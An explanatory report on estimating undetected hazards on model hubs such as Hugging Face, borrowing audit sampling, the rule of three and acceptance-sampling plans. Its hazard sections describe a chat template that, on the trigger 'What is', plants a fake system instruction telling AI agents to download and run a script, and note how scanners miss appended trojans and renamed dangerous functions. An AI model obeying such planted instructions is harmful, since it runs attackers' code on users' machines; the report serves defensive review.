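# Estimating undetected hazards in large model repositories from sampled review

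## Model hubs, their hazards and how they are reviewed

A model hub is a public site where anyone can upload and download AI models. Hugging Face, the best known, holds more than three million, far more than people can inspect. If reviewers open several thousand models and find nothing wrong, they still have to estimate how many harmful ones may remain among the rest. Auditors face the same problem with invoices, and epidemiologists with infections. Sampled review of model hubs appears to have no standard method, so most of the mathematics has to come from those fields, while the facts about hubs come from scans and studies of the hubs.

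### What a hub holds

Each model on a hub has a repository, a page with its files and the history of their changes. The largest files are usually the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A configuration file describes how the weights fit together. The model card is the uploader's description of the model, including its name, origin and licence. Language models usually also come with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads.

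Many repositories also contain ordinary program code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that a configuration file cannot describe a novel architecture, so its inventor has to ship Python code with the weights. A user who agrees to trust that code lets it run with the same privileges as any other program on the machine. The team analysed around 45,000 repositories with such code on five hubs.

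On 26 November 2026 the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). In August there were 2.96 million, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year report. The total therefore grew by roughly 3,000 repositories a day. Reviewing each new repository for ten minutes would take 500 hours of work a day, not counting the existing ones.

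Use of the hub is very uneven. In the August figures, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. A hazard therefore reaches few people in a typical repository but may reach millions in a popular one.

### Four hazards and what would prove them

A hazard here is a repository with a defined fault. Four faults matter, and they differ in the evidence that would establish each one.

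Malicious code leaves the clearest evidence, because a reviewer can read the file and work out what it does. It still needs a careful definition, because harmless models run code too. Pickle, the default format for weights in the widely used PyTorch library, allows files to run code by design, and Hugging Face warns in *Pickle Scanning* that loading a pickle file can execute arbitrary code. A count of models that could run dangerous code will therefore be much larger than a count of models that do. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) used a scanner's database that listed 16,977 Hugging Face models as unsafe in January 2026. One was a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, listed because it used pickle. Düzgün looked only for chat templates and hidden programs written to attack the user, and reported five repositories. The two figures measure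 different things, so quoting either as "the number of malicious models" leaves out what was counted.

A backdoor in a model's weights is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. No readable line in the repository describes it, so proving it exists requires showing the trigger and how it changes the model's output. A reviewer who does not know the trigger can run thousands of ordinary prompts without seeing the behaviour, so a clean review of weights is much weaker evidence of safety than a clean review of code.

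The word "backdoor" is also used more loosely, and in the database that Nguyen and colleagues used, it covers hidden changes to a model's architecture. Three of the five repositories from November are also borderline cases. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their chat template inserted a fake system instruction telling any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The phrase is a trigger, but the weights are not involved and anyone who reads the template can see the instruction. This attack belongs with malicious code because it can be confirmed by reading the files.

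A false label is a mismatch between what a repository claims to be and what it contains. The claim may concern identity (which model this is), origin (who made it, and from what) or licence. Proving a mismatch requires comparing the repository with something outside it, such as the original publisher's files or the licence of the model it derives from. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported on a wave of repositories posing as Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. Many false labels will be less conspicuous, such as a licence that the uploader of a working model had no right to grant, and malware scanners would not detect those.

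Prohibited behaviour is the hardest of the four to define, because proving it depends on a rule as well as a fact. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July the hub held more than 6,500 models, about 0.2% of its total, with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their training to refuse harmful requests. It is unclear whether those models break the policy, since removing safeguards differs from designing a tool for attacks. In early October the company took down one model marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber" but left up others with similar descriptions, and did not answer questions about the difference. Reviewers can measure how often a model refuses requests, but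 they have to judge what it was designed for, and two careful reviewers may disagree about the same repository.

Because of these differences, a single figure for "bad models" is of little use. Each class needs its own written definition, prevalence estimate and test, and passing one test doesn't show that a repository would pass the others. The classes also overlap. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from 24 November in which a supposed fine-tuned Llama model was actually a program for stealing passwords. That repository was falsely labelled and also contained malicious code, so adding up the classes would count it twice.

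### From upload to removal

Hugging Face scans files at each commit, when an uploader saves new or changed files. Its July 2026 documentation lists scans for malware, unsafe pickle files and secrets (passwords and access keys left in files by mistake), along with scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. The malware scan uses ClamAV, an antivirus engine that Cisco maintains for the hub. Since October 2025 the hub has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects scan results from many antivirus products.

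Coverage is narrower than that list suggests. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI describes a tool that catches exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a search, repeated every few hours, for models that execute code while loading, followed by a check on whether that code is malicious. Both searches concern code, so neither covers a backdoor spread through the weights or a false licence.

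File size can also limit which files are scanned. As of July, Hugging Face stated in *Malware Scanning* that it runs every file through ClamAV. By 29 November the documentation limited the scan to files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). That would exclude many weight files. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) gives a total of 2.56 petabytes for the 226,310 repositories with files in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. That averages about 11 GB per repository, though often spread over several files.

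ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a new account, Mir2k, that created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty placeholders named after models that had not yet been released. The account uploaded working language models to the other two, on 22 and 24 November. Each had a Windows trojan appended after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. Antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert. One of the two models has "9B" in its name, for nine billion parameters. At four bits each, these take up 4.5 GB, so the malware scan may have skipped the file because of its size.

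A repository that triggers no alert is not flagged, and human review then depends on somebody noticing a problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, users can report a repository for ethical or legal problems, for not working, or for another reason, and the report opens a public discussion. An outside researcher may also find the problem. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the clean chat templates with ones that made the model start every answer with a command for unpacking the trojan. A scan Düzgün ran the same day detected the two repositories. They were still online on 27 November, when the five malicious repositories had 2,428 downloads in total. KIberblick found that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November.

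A hazard can also persist after a scanner flags it. When a scan marks a file as unsafe, Hugging Face shows visitors a warning and advises the owner to remove the file. For breaches of the content policy, it can ask the user for changes, lower the repository's ranking, add an age-style tag, disable access or close the account, according to the wording archived by ConductAtlas. Several of these measures leave the repository online. Nguyen and colleagues found 594 references to the sentiment classifier with 655,000 downloads in 449 code repositories on GitHub, even though it had been flagged.

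A hazard can get through review because no scanner opened the file, the scanner that opened it was checking for something else, the uploader changed the file after the scan, or a person saw the flag and left the repository up. Hugging Face notes that a file with neither an "ok" nor an "infected" mark may still be waiting to be scanned, or its scan may have failed. Unflagged repositories, meaning those that no scanner marked as suspicious, therefore include both files that passed a scan and files that were never scanned.

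### Prevalence, sensitivity and specificity

JFrog warns its customers that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are not malicious, and that some malicious models are not marked. Three terms from medical testing help quantify these errors. Prevalence is the share of repositories in a defined population that are hazards. Sensitivity is the probability that an inspection flags a repository that is a hazard. Specificity is the probability that an inspection clears a repository that is not a hazard. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 repositories.

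| | Hazard | Not a hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| Cleared | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and specificity is 9,801 out of 9,900, or 99%. Even with a test this good, only 80 of the 179 flagged repositories, fewer than half, are hazards. If only one repository in the 10,000 were a hazard, the same test would raise about 100 false alarms and correctly flag at most one repository. On a real hub, nobody can fill in the whole table. Reviewers can check the 179 flagged repositories to learn how many are false alarms, but the test gives the 20 missed hazards the same result as the 9,801 harmless repositories it didn't flag.

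Prevalence also depends on the population and, in practice, on the sampling frame, which is the list of repositories from which the sample is drawn. Düzgün's five repositories amount to 1.5 per million public model repositories, or 22 per million of those with GGUF files. Both figures are correct, but they include only the repositories that the scan found.

A sampling frame needs a date, because some 3,000 new repositories appear each day, and rules for entries such as Mir2k's empty placeholders, which add to the denominator but cannot infect anyone. It also needs to state which services it covers. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the malicious files still available from Ollama, a separate service for downloading models. A sample of any size from Hugging Face's list would have missed that copy.

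### Three aims

Reviewers may want to certify an upper limit on the number of hazards, estimate that number, or catch as many hazards as they can. A review plan that suits one of these goals can be nearly useless for another.

Certifying means stating, with a chosen level of confidence, that prevalence does not exceed a tolerable rate fixed in advance. A random sample with no hazards in it can support such a statement if the reviewers know how often they recognise a hazard when they see one. Estimating is more demanding because it requires a best figure for the hazards present and a range around it. A random sample will often contain no cases of a rare fault, in which case the range extends down to zero and the best figure is not very informative.

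A targeted search is better than a random sample for finding hazards. All five repositories from November advertised themselves as uncensored or abliterated, so a reviewer looking for malware could have searched for those words and narrowed three million repositories to a few thousand. A random sample of 3,000 repositories from the whole hub would have missed all five about 995 times in 1,000. However, the results of the targeted search cannot be scaled up to the hub, because it selected repositories that looked suspicious. A random sample that finds no hazards still supports an upper limit on how common such repositories are.

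## Audit risk and detection risk applied to a model hub

A company's auditor has to sign an opinion on accounts that nobody could check entry by entry. To keep the chance of a wrong opinion low, auditors split it into three parts, which textbooks usually multiply:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress set up to oversee the audits of public companies, defines these terms in *AS 1101*. Audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts containing a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter. Inherent risk is how susceptible the accounts are to such a misstatement, leaving aside the company's own checks. Control risk is the risk that those checks neither prevent the misstatement nor catch it in time.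 Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures also miss it. An auditor can only assess inherent and control risk, but can lower detection risk by doing more work.

On a model hub, inherent risk corresponds to how often people upload hazards, and control risk to how often scanners let them through. Detection risk is the probability that a sampled review fails to reveal a hazard rate above the tolerable level.

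European law already applies these terms to online platforms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) covers audits of services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors must analyse inherent, control and detection risk for each legal obligation. If they rely on a sample, they must choose its size and method to minimise detection risk, without interference from the platform, and justify the choice in their report. The articles on risk analysis and sampling set no numerical limit. In the regulation, detection risk is the risk of missing a false or incomplete statement by the platform that bears on its compliance, rather than a harmful item that a user uploaded.

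### The American sampling standard

The PCAOB's *AS 2315* governs audit sampling, and most of its rules have a counterpart on a model hub. It divides the auditor's uncertainty into sampling risk and nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance that the auditor would have reached a different conclusion by applying the same test to every item, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers every other source of error, such as choosing an unsuitable test or failing to recognise a misstatement in a document the auditor has read, and it remains even when the auditor examines every item.

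Incorrect acceptance means concluding from a sample that the accounts are sound when they contain a material misstatement, and incorrect rejection means concluding that they contain one when they don't. The PCAOB treats incorrect rejection as a problem of efficiency, because it normally leads to further work that corrects the error. Nothing prompts a second look after an incorrect acceptance. Similarly, a hub reviewer who wrongly concludes that prevalence is above the limit will waste some hours, but one who wrongly concludes that it is below the limit will probably stop looking.

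The limit, called the tolerable rate, comes from tests of a company's controls, where auditors count deviations such as payments without a required approval. PCAOB gives the example of a 5% tolerable rate and a sample of 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low, because a population with a 5% deviation rate would produce a sample with none only about 4.6% of the time. Two deviations would be too many, because the same population would produce two or fewer about 42% of the time.

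Hub reviewers who adopt the auditors' sampling method should not also adopt their 5% tolerable rate. Auditors can tolerate a fair number of deviations because a payment without an approval may still be proper. But a hazard is itself a fault in the repository. On the 3.27 million public model repositories that Düzgün scanned in November, a 5% tolerable rate would allow about 164,000 hazards, and even 1% would allow 32,700.

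The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, such as one that could exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself. Auditors then sample only from the remaining items. On a hub, the obvious candidates for individual review are the most downloaded models. The 1.5% of models that drew almost all downloads in August came to about 44,000 repositories, which would take about 7,400 hours to review at ten minutes each.

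Auditors also need a rule for items they select but cannot examine, perhaps because the paperwork is missing. In a test of controls, they should ordinarily count such an item as a deviation. In a test of amounts, they should look for other evidence unless treating the item as misstated would leave their conclusion unchanged. They should also ask why they could not examine it, since the reason may bear on the risk of fraud. Under the same rule, a hub reviewer who cannot open three repositories in a sample of 217 has to count them as three hazards, a rate of 1.4%. Replacing them with three that do open would bias the result towards safety, because an uploader with something to hide has a reason to make a file hard to inspect.

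One paragraph of the standard, paragraph .11 on nonsampling risk, will change on 15 December 2026. It currently ends by saying that auditors can make this risk negligible through adequate planning, supervision and "proper conduct of a firm's audit practice", and refers to AS 1110, a quality-control standard. The new wording, adopted in PCAOB (2024), drops the reference because the board will rescind AS 1110 on the same day. It also drops the word "practice". The definition of nonsampling risk and the expectation that auditors can make it negligible stay the same. PCAOB (2025) postponed the change by a year, and PCAOB (2026) kept the new date when it revised the related quality-control rules in September.

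### A worked example

The multiplication appears in an appendix to AS 2315, which splits detection risk into two factors: the risk that analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's, miss the problem, and the risk that the detailed sample misses it. The PCAOB cautions that the model is not a complete formula, although some auditors find it useful for planning. A hub review with no analytical procedures can set the first factor to 1, which leaves the three-part version.

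Suppose a reviewing body accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets the tolerable rate at 1%. It has no good figure for how often people upload hazards, so it sets inherent risk at 1, the most cautious value. For control risk it uses 44%, the share of 41 malicious Hugging Face models that the scanner PickleScan missed in a test by Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. The allowable detection risk is then

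0.05 / (1 × 0.44) = 0.114, or about 11%.

If 1% of repositories are hazards, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is 0.99 to the power n. That chance drops below 11.4% at 217 repositories. Without any credit for the scanners it would have to drop below 5%, which takes 299. The scanners therefore seem to save the reviewers 82 inspections, just over a quarter of the work. The same calculation for other values of control risk gives these sample sizes, assuming in each case that reviewers find nothing:

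| Control risk | Allowable detection risk | Sample needed at a 1% tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 299 |
| 50% | 10% | 230 |
| 44% | 11.4% | 217 |
| 10% | 50% | 69 |
| 5% | 100% | 0 |

A hub reviewer should be suspicious of the last row. By this arithmetic, a scanner that missed only one malicious file in twenty would make human review unnecessary, however many malicious files people uploaded.

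### A miss rate is not a control risk

The 44% is a poor match for control risk because it measures how many individual files a scanner missed, and only among malicious models that Ali and Case's own tool had caught. For this formula, PCAOB defines control risk as the chance that a company's controls fail to prevent or detect misstatements equal to the tolerable amount, which is a judgement about the account as a whole.

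If 2% of uploads are hazards and the hub removes everything the scanner flags, the 44% of hazards that get through leave a prevalence of about 0.9%, which is under the limit. If 3% of uploads are hazards, prevalence ends up at about 1.3%, which is over the limit. The hub crosses the limit when roughly 2.2% of uploads are hazards. Random variation in what the scanner misses has little effect on whether the hub is over the limit. If 2% of 3.27 million uploads were hazards and the scanner missed each one independently, around 29,000 would get through, give or take a few hundred. The probability that the hub is over the limit therefore depends on how many hazards people upload, which was not measured in the example.

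A sample from the live hub already reflects the scanners' work, because there are fewer hazards left to find. Reducing the sample from 299 to 217 would count that work twice, so the sample should stay at 299 unless the reviewers have a separate reason to put the chance that the hub is over the limit at 44%.

Even with a well-founded 44%, the 5% audit risk is easy to misread. It is the chance, before anyone draws the sample, that a hub has hazards and the sample misses them. The chance that a hub has hazards once its sample has come back clean is higher. If 440 of 1,000 hubs have a hazard prevalence of 1% and the other 560 have no hazards, samples of 217 would come back clean for all 560 and for about 50 of the 440. Those 50 are 5% of all the hubs but 8% of the 610 with clean samples.

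A 5% risk level that suits an audit may not suit a model hub. The PCAOB notes that risk levels from sampling in other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit combines many interrelated tests and sources of evidence. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk on one account can also rely on bank confirmations, interviews and last year's audit, while a hub reviewer may have little beyond the scanners and the sample.

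### When scanners and reviewers miss the same things

Multiplying the risks also assumes that scanners and reviewers fail independently. Suppose scanners miss 44 of 100 hazards, and reviewers miss 10% of hazards overall. If the failures are independent, reviewers will miss about four of the 44. If the same tricks fool both, all ten of the reviewers' misses may be among the 44, in which case ten hazards go undetected and the reviewers' miss rate on hazards the scanners missed is 23%.

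The PCAOB calls the component risks independent, but it defines the sampling risk in the formula as the risk of missing a misstatement given that the controls and analytical procedures have already missed it. Multiplying the risks is valid with this conditional figure. A hub would have to measure it on hazards that its scanners had missed, because testing reviewers on well-known malware would give a different and probably lower estimate of the risk.

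Reviewers and scanners are likely to miss some of the same files. Ali and Case explain that existing scanners rely on lists of dangerous functions, and that attackers get past them by calling an equivalent function that is not on the list. A reviewer who searches the code for the same names will miss the same files. The scanners also missed the trojans that Mir2k appended to two language models, and a reviewer who read the configuration and then ran the model would have noticed nothing either. Reviewers add most when they work differently from the scanners, for example by recording what a file does to the computer as it loads.

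### Errors that a larger sample cannot fix

In the appendix, the PCAOB assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible because of the firm's quality controls. This is optimistic even for finance. According to the *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* for the board's new quality-control standard, inspectors found that in about 40% of the public-company audits they reviewed in 2022, the auditor had not obtained enough evidence to support the opinion, up from 34% in 2021 and 29% in 2020. These figures cover only the inspected audits, and insufficient evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, but they are hard to reconcile with a negligible risk.

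Careful reviewers might come reasonably close to meeting the assumption for malicious code in a readable file, but they can't be expected to for backdoors in weights, because they usually don't know the trigger. In the worked example, if reviewers recognised only half of the hazards they opened, a hub with 1% prevalence would pass the 217-repository test 34% of the time instead of 11%. If they recognised none, it would always pass. Reviewing all 3.27 million repositories would eliminate sampling risk, but reviewers would still miss the hazards they can't recognise. The better planning and supervision that PCAOB prescribes help when a reviewer might misapply a test that works, but they help much less when nobody has a reliable test.

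### Harm does not add up like money

Auditors can express misstatements in one unit, dollars, so two errors of $500 matter about as much as one of $1,000. If a sample of 50 invoices out of 1,000 contains overstatements totaling $3,000, the auditor can project $60,000 for the whole account and compare it with the tolerable amount.

Auditors can measure misstatements in money, but hazards on a model hub have no common unit. In the spring of 2026, Ali and Case found a model on Hugging Face containing a reverse shell, a program that gives an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. Users had downloaded it 108 times in the three days before it was detected. Another malicious repository might never get a visitor, yet a count of hazards would treat the two the same. A hub could stay well under a 1% tolerable rate and still do serious harm through a single popular model, or exceed the rate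 because of abandoned uploads that nobody opens. Weighting repositories by downloads would help, although a download by a student and one by a hospital don't create the same exposure.

Model reviewers can borrow more from audit practice than the full examination of large items. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider the nature and cause of the misstatements they find, and fraud ordinarily calls for a wider inquiry than error. Hiding a trojan in a model is deliberate, as fraud is, so a reviewer who finds one should look at everything else the account has uploaded before calculating a rate. The reviewer should record those extra findings separately because they did not come from the random sample.

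### Repositories missing from the list

An auditor who samples a company's recorded debts cannot discover a debt that the company never recorded. To find it, the auditor has to start from records that would show it, such as later payments, and compare them with the accounts. The PCAOB gives this as an example of matching the sampled population to the purpose of the test, and sampled reviews of model hubs have the same problem.

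The practical sampling frame for Hugging Face is the list of models that its API returns. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) collected 1.86 million models this way, by paging through lists of at most 1,000 at a time. An outsider's list omits private repositories, which only their owners and people they authorise can see. These pose little danger to the public while private, but an owner can publish one after the reviewers have drawn their sample.

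Gated repositories are on the list, so a sample can include them, but the uploader controls access to the files. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), users often need only agree to share their username and email address, while some models require more information or acceptance of specific terms. If the uploader refuses access, the reviewer cannot examine the sampled repository, and under the audit rule it counts against the hub unless the reviewer can get the files another way, perhaps from the hub's operator.

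Deleted repositories are the hardest to account for. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) identified 8,164 compressed copies of models with their safeguards removed. One account, Triangle104, had published 936 of them, but its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the data was collected. A sample from the hub's current list cannot include any of those 936, although people may still have them on their computers and other accounts may have copied them.

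*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in audits of social media platforms. A sample drawn before moderation shows what people upload, while one drawn afterwards shows what users are likely to see. A clean sample from a hub's live list can support a claim about what is available now, but it is poor evidence about inherent risk, because moderators may already have removed many of the hazards people uploaded.

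A hub's operator could work back from its upload logs, much as an auditor works back from payments. Outsiders could save dated copies of the public list and investigate the names that disappear. They could also start from software that uses the models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model, and tracing a sample of those references would turn up models that have left the hub or were never on it. But a log entry or a reference shows only that a repository existed, and reviewers can inspect it only if someone kept the files.

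## What a random sample of models can certify

If a reviewing body inspects a random sample from a dated list of every public repository on a hub and finds no hazards, the number of hazards that could remain on the list depends on the size of the sample and the length of the list. The limits calculated here apply if reviewers recognise every hazard they inspect. If they miss some, the true limits are higher.

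### The chance of a clean sample

Let N be the number of repositories on the list, M the number of hazards among them, and n the number that reviewers draw, never taking the same one twice. The first repository is harmless with probability (N − M)/N. If it is, N − M − 1 harmless ones remain among the other N − 1, so the second is harmless with probability (N − M − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing for n draws and multiplying gives the exact chance of a clean sample, which statisticians call a hypergeometric probability:

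P(no hazards) = (N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

With ten repositories, two hazards and a sample of three, this is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47%.

The same number comes out if one follows the hazards instead of the draws. One hazard stays out of the sample with probability 7/10, the other then stays out with probability 6/9, and the product is again 47%. This route needs only M fractions, however large the sample is. When hazards are few, each fraction is close to 1 − n/N, so

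P(no hazards) ≈ (1 − n/N)^M.

When the sample is a small part of the hub, removing a repository hardly changes the mix of those that remain. Each draw then has nearly the same chance of hitting a hazard, namely the prevalence p = M/N, and

P(no hazards) ≈ (1 − p)^n.

This last version is the binomial approximation. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), a standard under the International Plant Protection Convention, allows national plant protection agencies to use it when they check shipments of goods such as fruit and timber for pests, provided the sample is under 5% of the shipment. Even a sample of 100,000 from the 3,273,389 repositories in Düzgün's scan would meet that condition.

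These formulas hold wherever the hazards are. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* that the items are fixed and only the order of inspection is random. An uploader who cannot predict the draw therefore cannot change the odds that his hazards are drawn by putting them all in one account or giving them innocent names. Reviewers lose this protection if they pick repositories that seem like a fair mix instead of drawing them at random.

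### The rule of three

To get an upper limit from a clean sample, reviewers look for the prevalence at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance. A higher prevalence would have made their result rarer still, so they exclude it at 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

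This is the rule of three. The constant changes with the confidence level, to 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%, so *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a commentary on early clinical trials, recommends the general formula.

According to the commentary, the choice of level may matter most when the data are preliminary, as they would be in a hub's first review.

Medicine uses the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement and notes that, paradoxically, it can make a side effect nobody has seen look more frequent than it is. This happens when people read the upper limit as an estimate. If reviewers find no hazards in a random sample of 300 repositories, they can report that the true rate is below about 1%, but they would report the same limit if the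 true rate were one in a million.

For the hub of 3,273,389 repositories, clean samples of different sizes give these results at 95% confidence:

| Clean sample | Share of the hub | Upper limit on prevalence | Number of hazards excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.009% | 1% | about 32,500 or more |
| 3,000 | 0.09% | 0.1% | about 3,270 or more |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.03% | about 980 or more |
| 96,600 | 3% | 0.003% | 100 or more |
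| 1,475,000 | 45% | 0.00015% | 5 or more |

At ten minutes per repository, reviewing the sample of 300 takes 50 hours and reviewing the sample of 10,000 takes about 1,670. Ruling out the presence of 100 or more hazards takes 16,100 hours, and ruling out five or more takes about 246,000.

### A low rate and a handful of hazards

The first row of the table would be nearly the same for a hub a tenth of the size. To exclude a 1% rate at 95% confidence, IPPC lists a sample of 258 for a shipment of 1,000 units, 294 for 10,000 and 298 for 100,000, and the number stops growing after that. If one repository in a hundred is a hazard, each draw has a 1% chance of finding one, whether the hub holds a hundred thousand repositories or three million.

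When a hub holds only a handful of hazards, the chance of finding one depends on the share of the hub that reviewers inspect, because each hazardous repository has a probability of n/N of being in the sample. If the hub holds five hazards, the number Düzgün's scan found, a sample of 10,000 repositories (0.305% of the hub) includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00305)^5, or 1.5%. To raise that probability to 95%, reviewers would have to sample about 45% of the hub, or 95% of it if there were only one hazard.

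The binomial approximation fails when there are so few hazards. For five hazards, it gives a sample size of about 1.96 million reviews, nearly half a million too many, because it ignores that each review leaves fewer models unreviewed. The approximation based on each hazard's chance of being sampled is more accurate. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since a few missing items may be enough for a weapon. They choose a sample likely to include at least one defective item if the defective items add up to a significant quantity of nuclear material. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the International Atomic Energy Agency's approximate formula gives a sample at most three items larger than the exact formula does in all relevant cases.

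*Missing data as data* uses burglaries to illustrate the value of near-complete coverage. Reports of no burglary from 99% of a city's residents are much stronger evidence that none occurred than the same reports from 10%. If there were a single victim, a random sample of 99% of residents would miss that person 1% of the time, while a random sample of 10% would miss them 90% of the time.

A rule such as "review 1% of every hub" therefore gives uneven protection. On a hub of 1,000 repositories, it means ten reviews, and a clean result puts an upper limit of about 26% on prevalence. On Hugging Face, it means about 32,700 reviews, and a clean result puts the upper limit at 0.009%.

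### When the sample contains hazards

Once reviewers find a hazard, the rule of three no longer applies, but the same reasoning does. They look for the prevalence at which a sample would contain as few hazards as theirs, or fewer, only 5% of the time. With one finding the equation is

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05,

where the first term is the chance of no hazards and the second the chance of exactly one. Its solution is close to 4.7/n. Limits of this kind are called exact, or Clopper-Pearson, limits after the two statisticians who published them in 1934. For a sample of 10,000 from the hub they give:

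| Hazards in the sample | Simple projection to the hub | 95% upper limit for the hub |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 980 |
| 1 | 327 | 1,550 |
| 2 | 655 | 2,060 |
| 5 | 1,637 | 3,440 |

These limits are one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. Many statistics programs instead report a two-sided interval, with 2.5% on each side. If a sample of 10,000 models contains one hazard, the two-sided interval runs from about 8 to about 1,820 hazards on the hub. If the sample contains none, the interval's upper end is 3.7/n rather than 3/n, so a report has to state which kind of limit it uses.

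The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, publishes similar limits for its examiners. In the OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), finding one exception in a sample of 299 raises the 95% limit from 1% to 1.58%, and finding two raises it to 2.09%. One exception in 299 is a rate of 0.33%, which is below the 1% tolerance, but the OCC warns examiners that a low rate in the sample does not establish that the population is within tolerance.

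The OCC also gives an example of using one sample for several tests. Examiners check 230 mortgages against three laws and find two violations of one law, one of another and none of the third. They write a separate statement for each law, with upper limits on the violation rate of 2.30%, 1.68% and 1% at 90% confidence. Hub reviewers could do the same for malicious code, backdoors, false labels and prohibited behaviour if they had a reliable inspection for each. However, if they make four statements at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, reviewers can make each statement at 98.75% confidence, which raises the clean sample needed for a 1% limit from 299 models to 437.

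### Plans that allow no findings

Factories use the same mathematics to accept or reject deliveries. A sampling plan sets a sample size n and an acceptance number c, and the factory rejects the delivery if the sample contains more than c defective items (NIST, *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*). In a zero-acceptance plan, c is 0. Auditors use a similar method called discovery sampling, in which they choose a sample large enough that it would probably contain at least one case if the rate reached a critical level, and investigate more widely if they find one.

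Industry has moved towards zero-acceptance plans. SAE's *Zero Acceptance Number Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* calls plans with other acceptance numbers "no longer desirable". ASQ's *Zero Acceptance Number Sampling Plans* offers tables meant to protect the buyer at least as well as an older military standard, with less inspection. The plans do save inspection when quality is nearly perfect, but Minitab's *How do I create an accept on none (C=0) acceptance sampling plan?* says that otherwise the buyer rejects more deliveries and will probably inspect more items in total.

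In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a plan for deliveries of 1,000 parts samples 134 and allows up to three defects. It accepts about 97% of deliveries that are 1% defective and 8% of those that are 5% defective. A zero-acceptance plan, which allows no defects in the sample, needs only 49 parts to be equally strict with deliveries that are 5% defective, but it rejects about 40% of those that are 1% defective.

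A hub with a tolerable rate of 1% would face the same choice. Suppose its true prevalence is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit:

| Findings allowed | Reviews needed for a 1% limit | Chance that this hub fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% |
| 3 | 773 | 1% |

If a failed review only leads to more reviewing, 26% may be acceptable. If it closes the hub or triggers a fine, the extra 329 reviews needed to allow two findings seem worthwhile. A two-stage plan is a compromise. Under ISO (2022), an international standard that also covers financial audits, reviewers accept after a clean first sample, reject after many findings, and draw a second sample if the result falls in between.

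The IPPC stresses that an acceptance number of zero in the sample does not mean a tolerance of zero in the shipment. A body that can tolerate no malicious repositories must still choose a rate above zero to test against because, as the OCC says, only a full inspection can exclude every rate above zero.

### Adding a prior

Like the 5% audit risk, the 95% in these limits is a probability that applies before the sample is drawn. Many readers want the probability that prevalence is below the limit given a clean sample. Bayesian methods can provide this, but only with a prior, which specifies how likely each prevalence was before the sample was reviewed.

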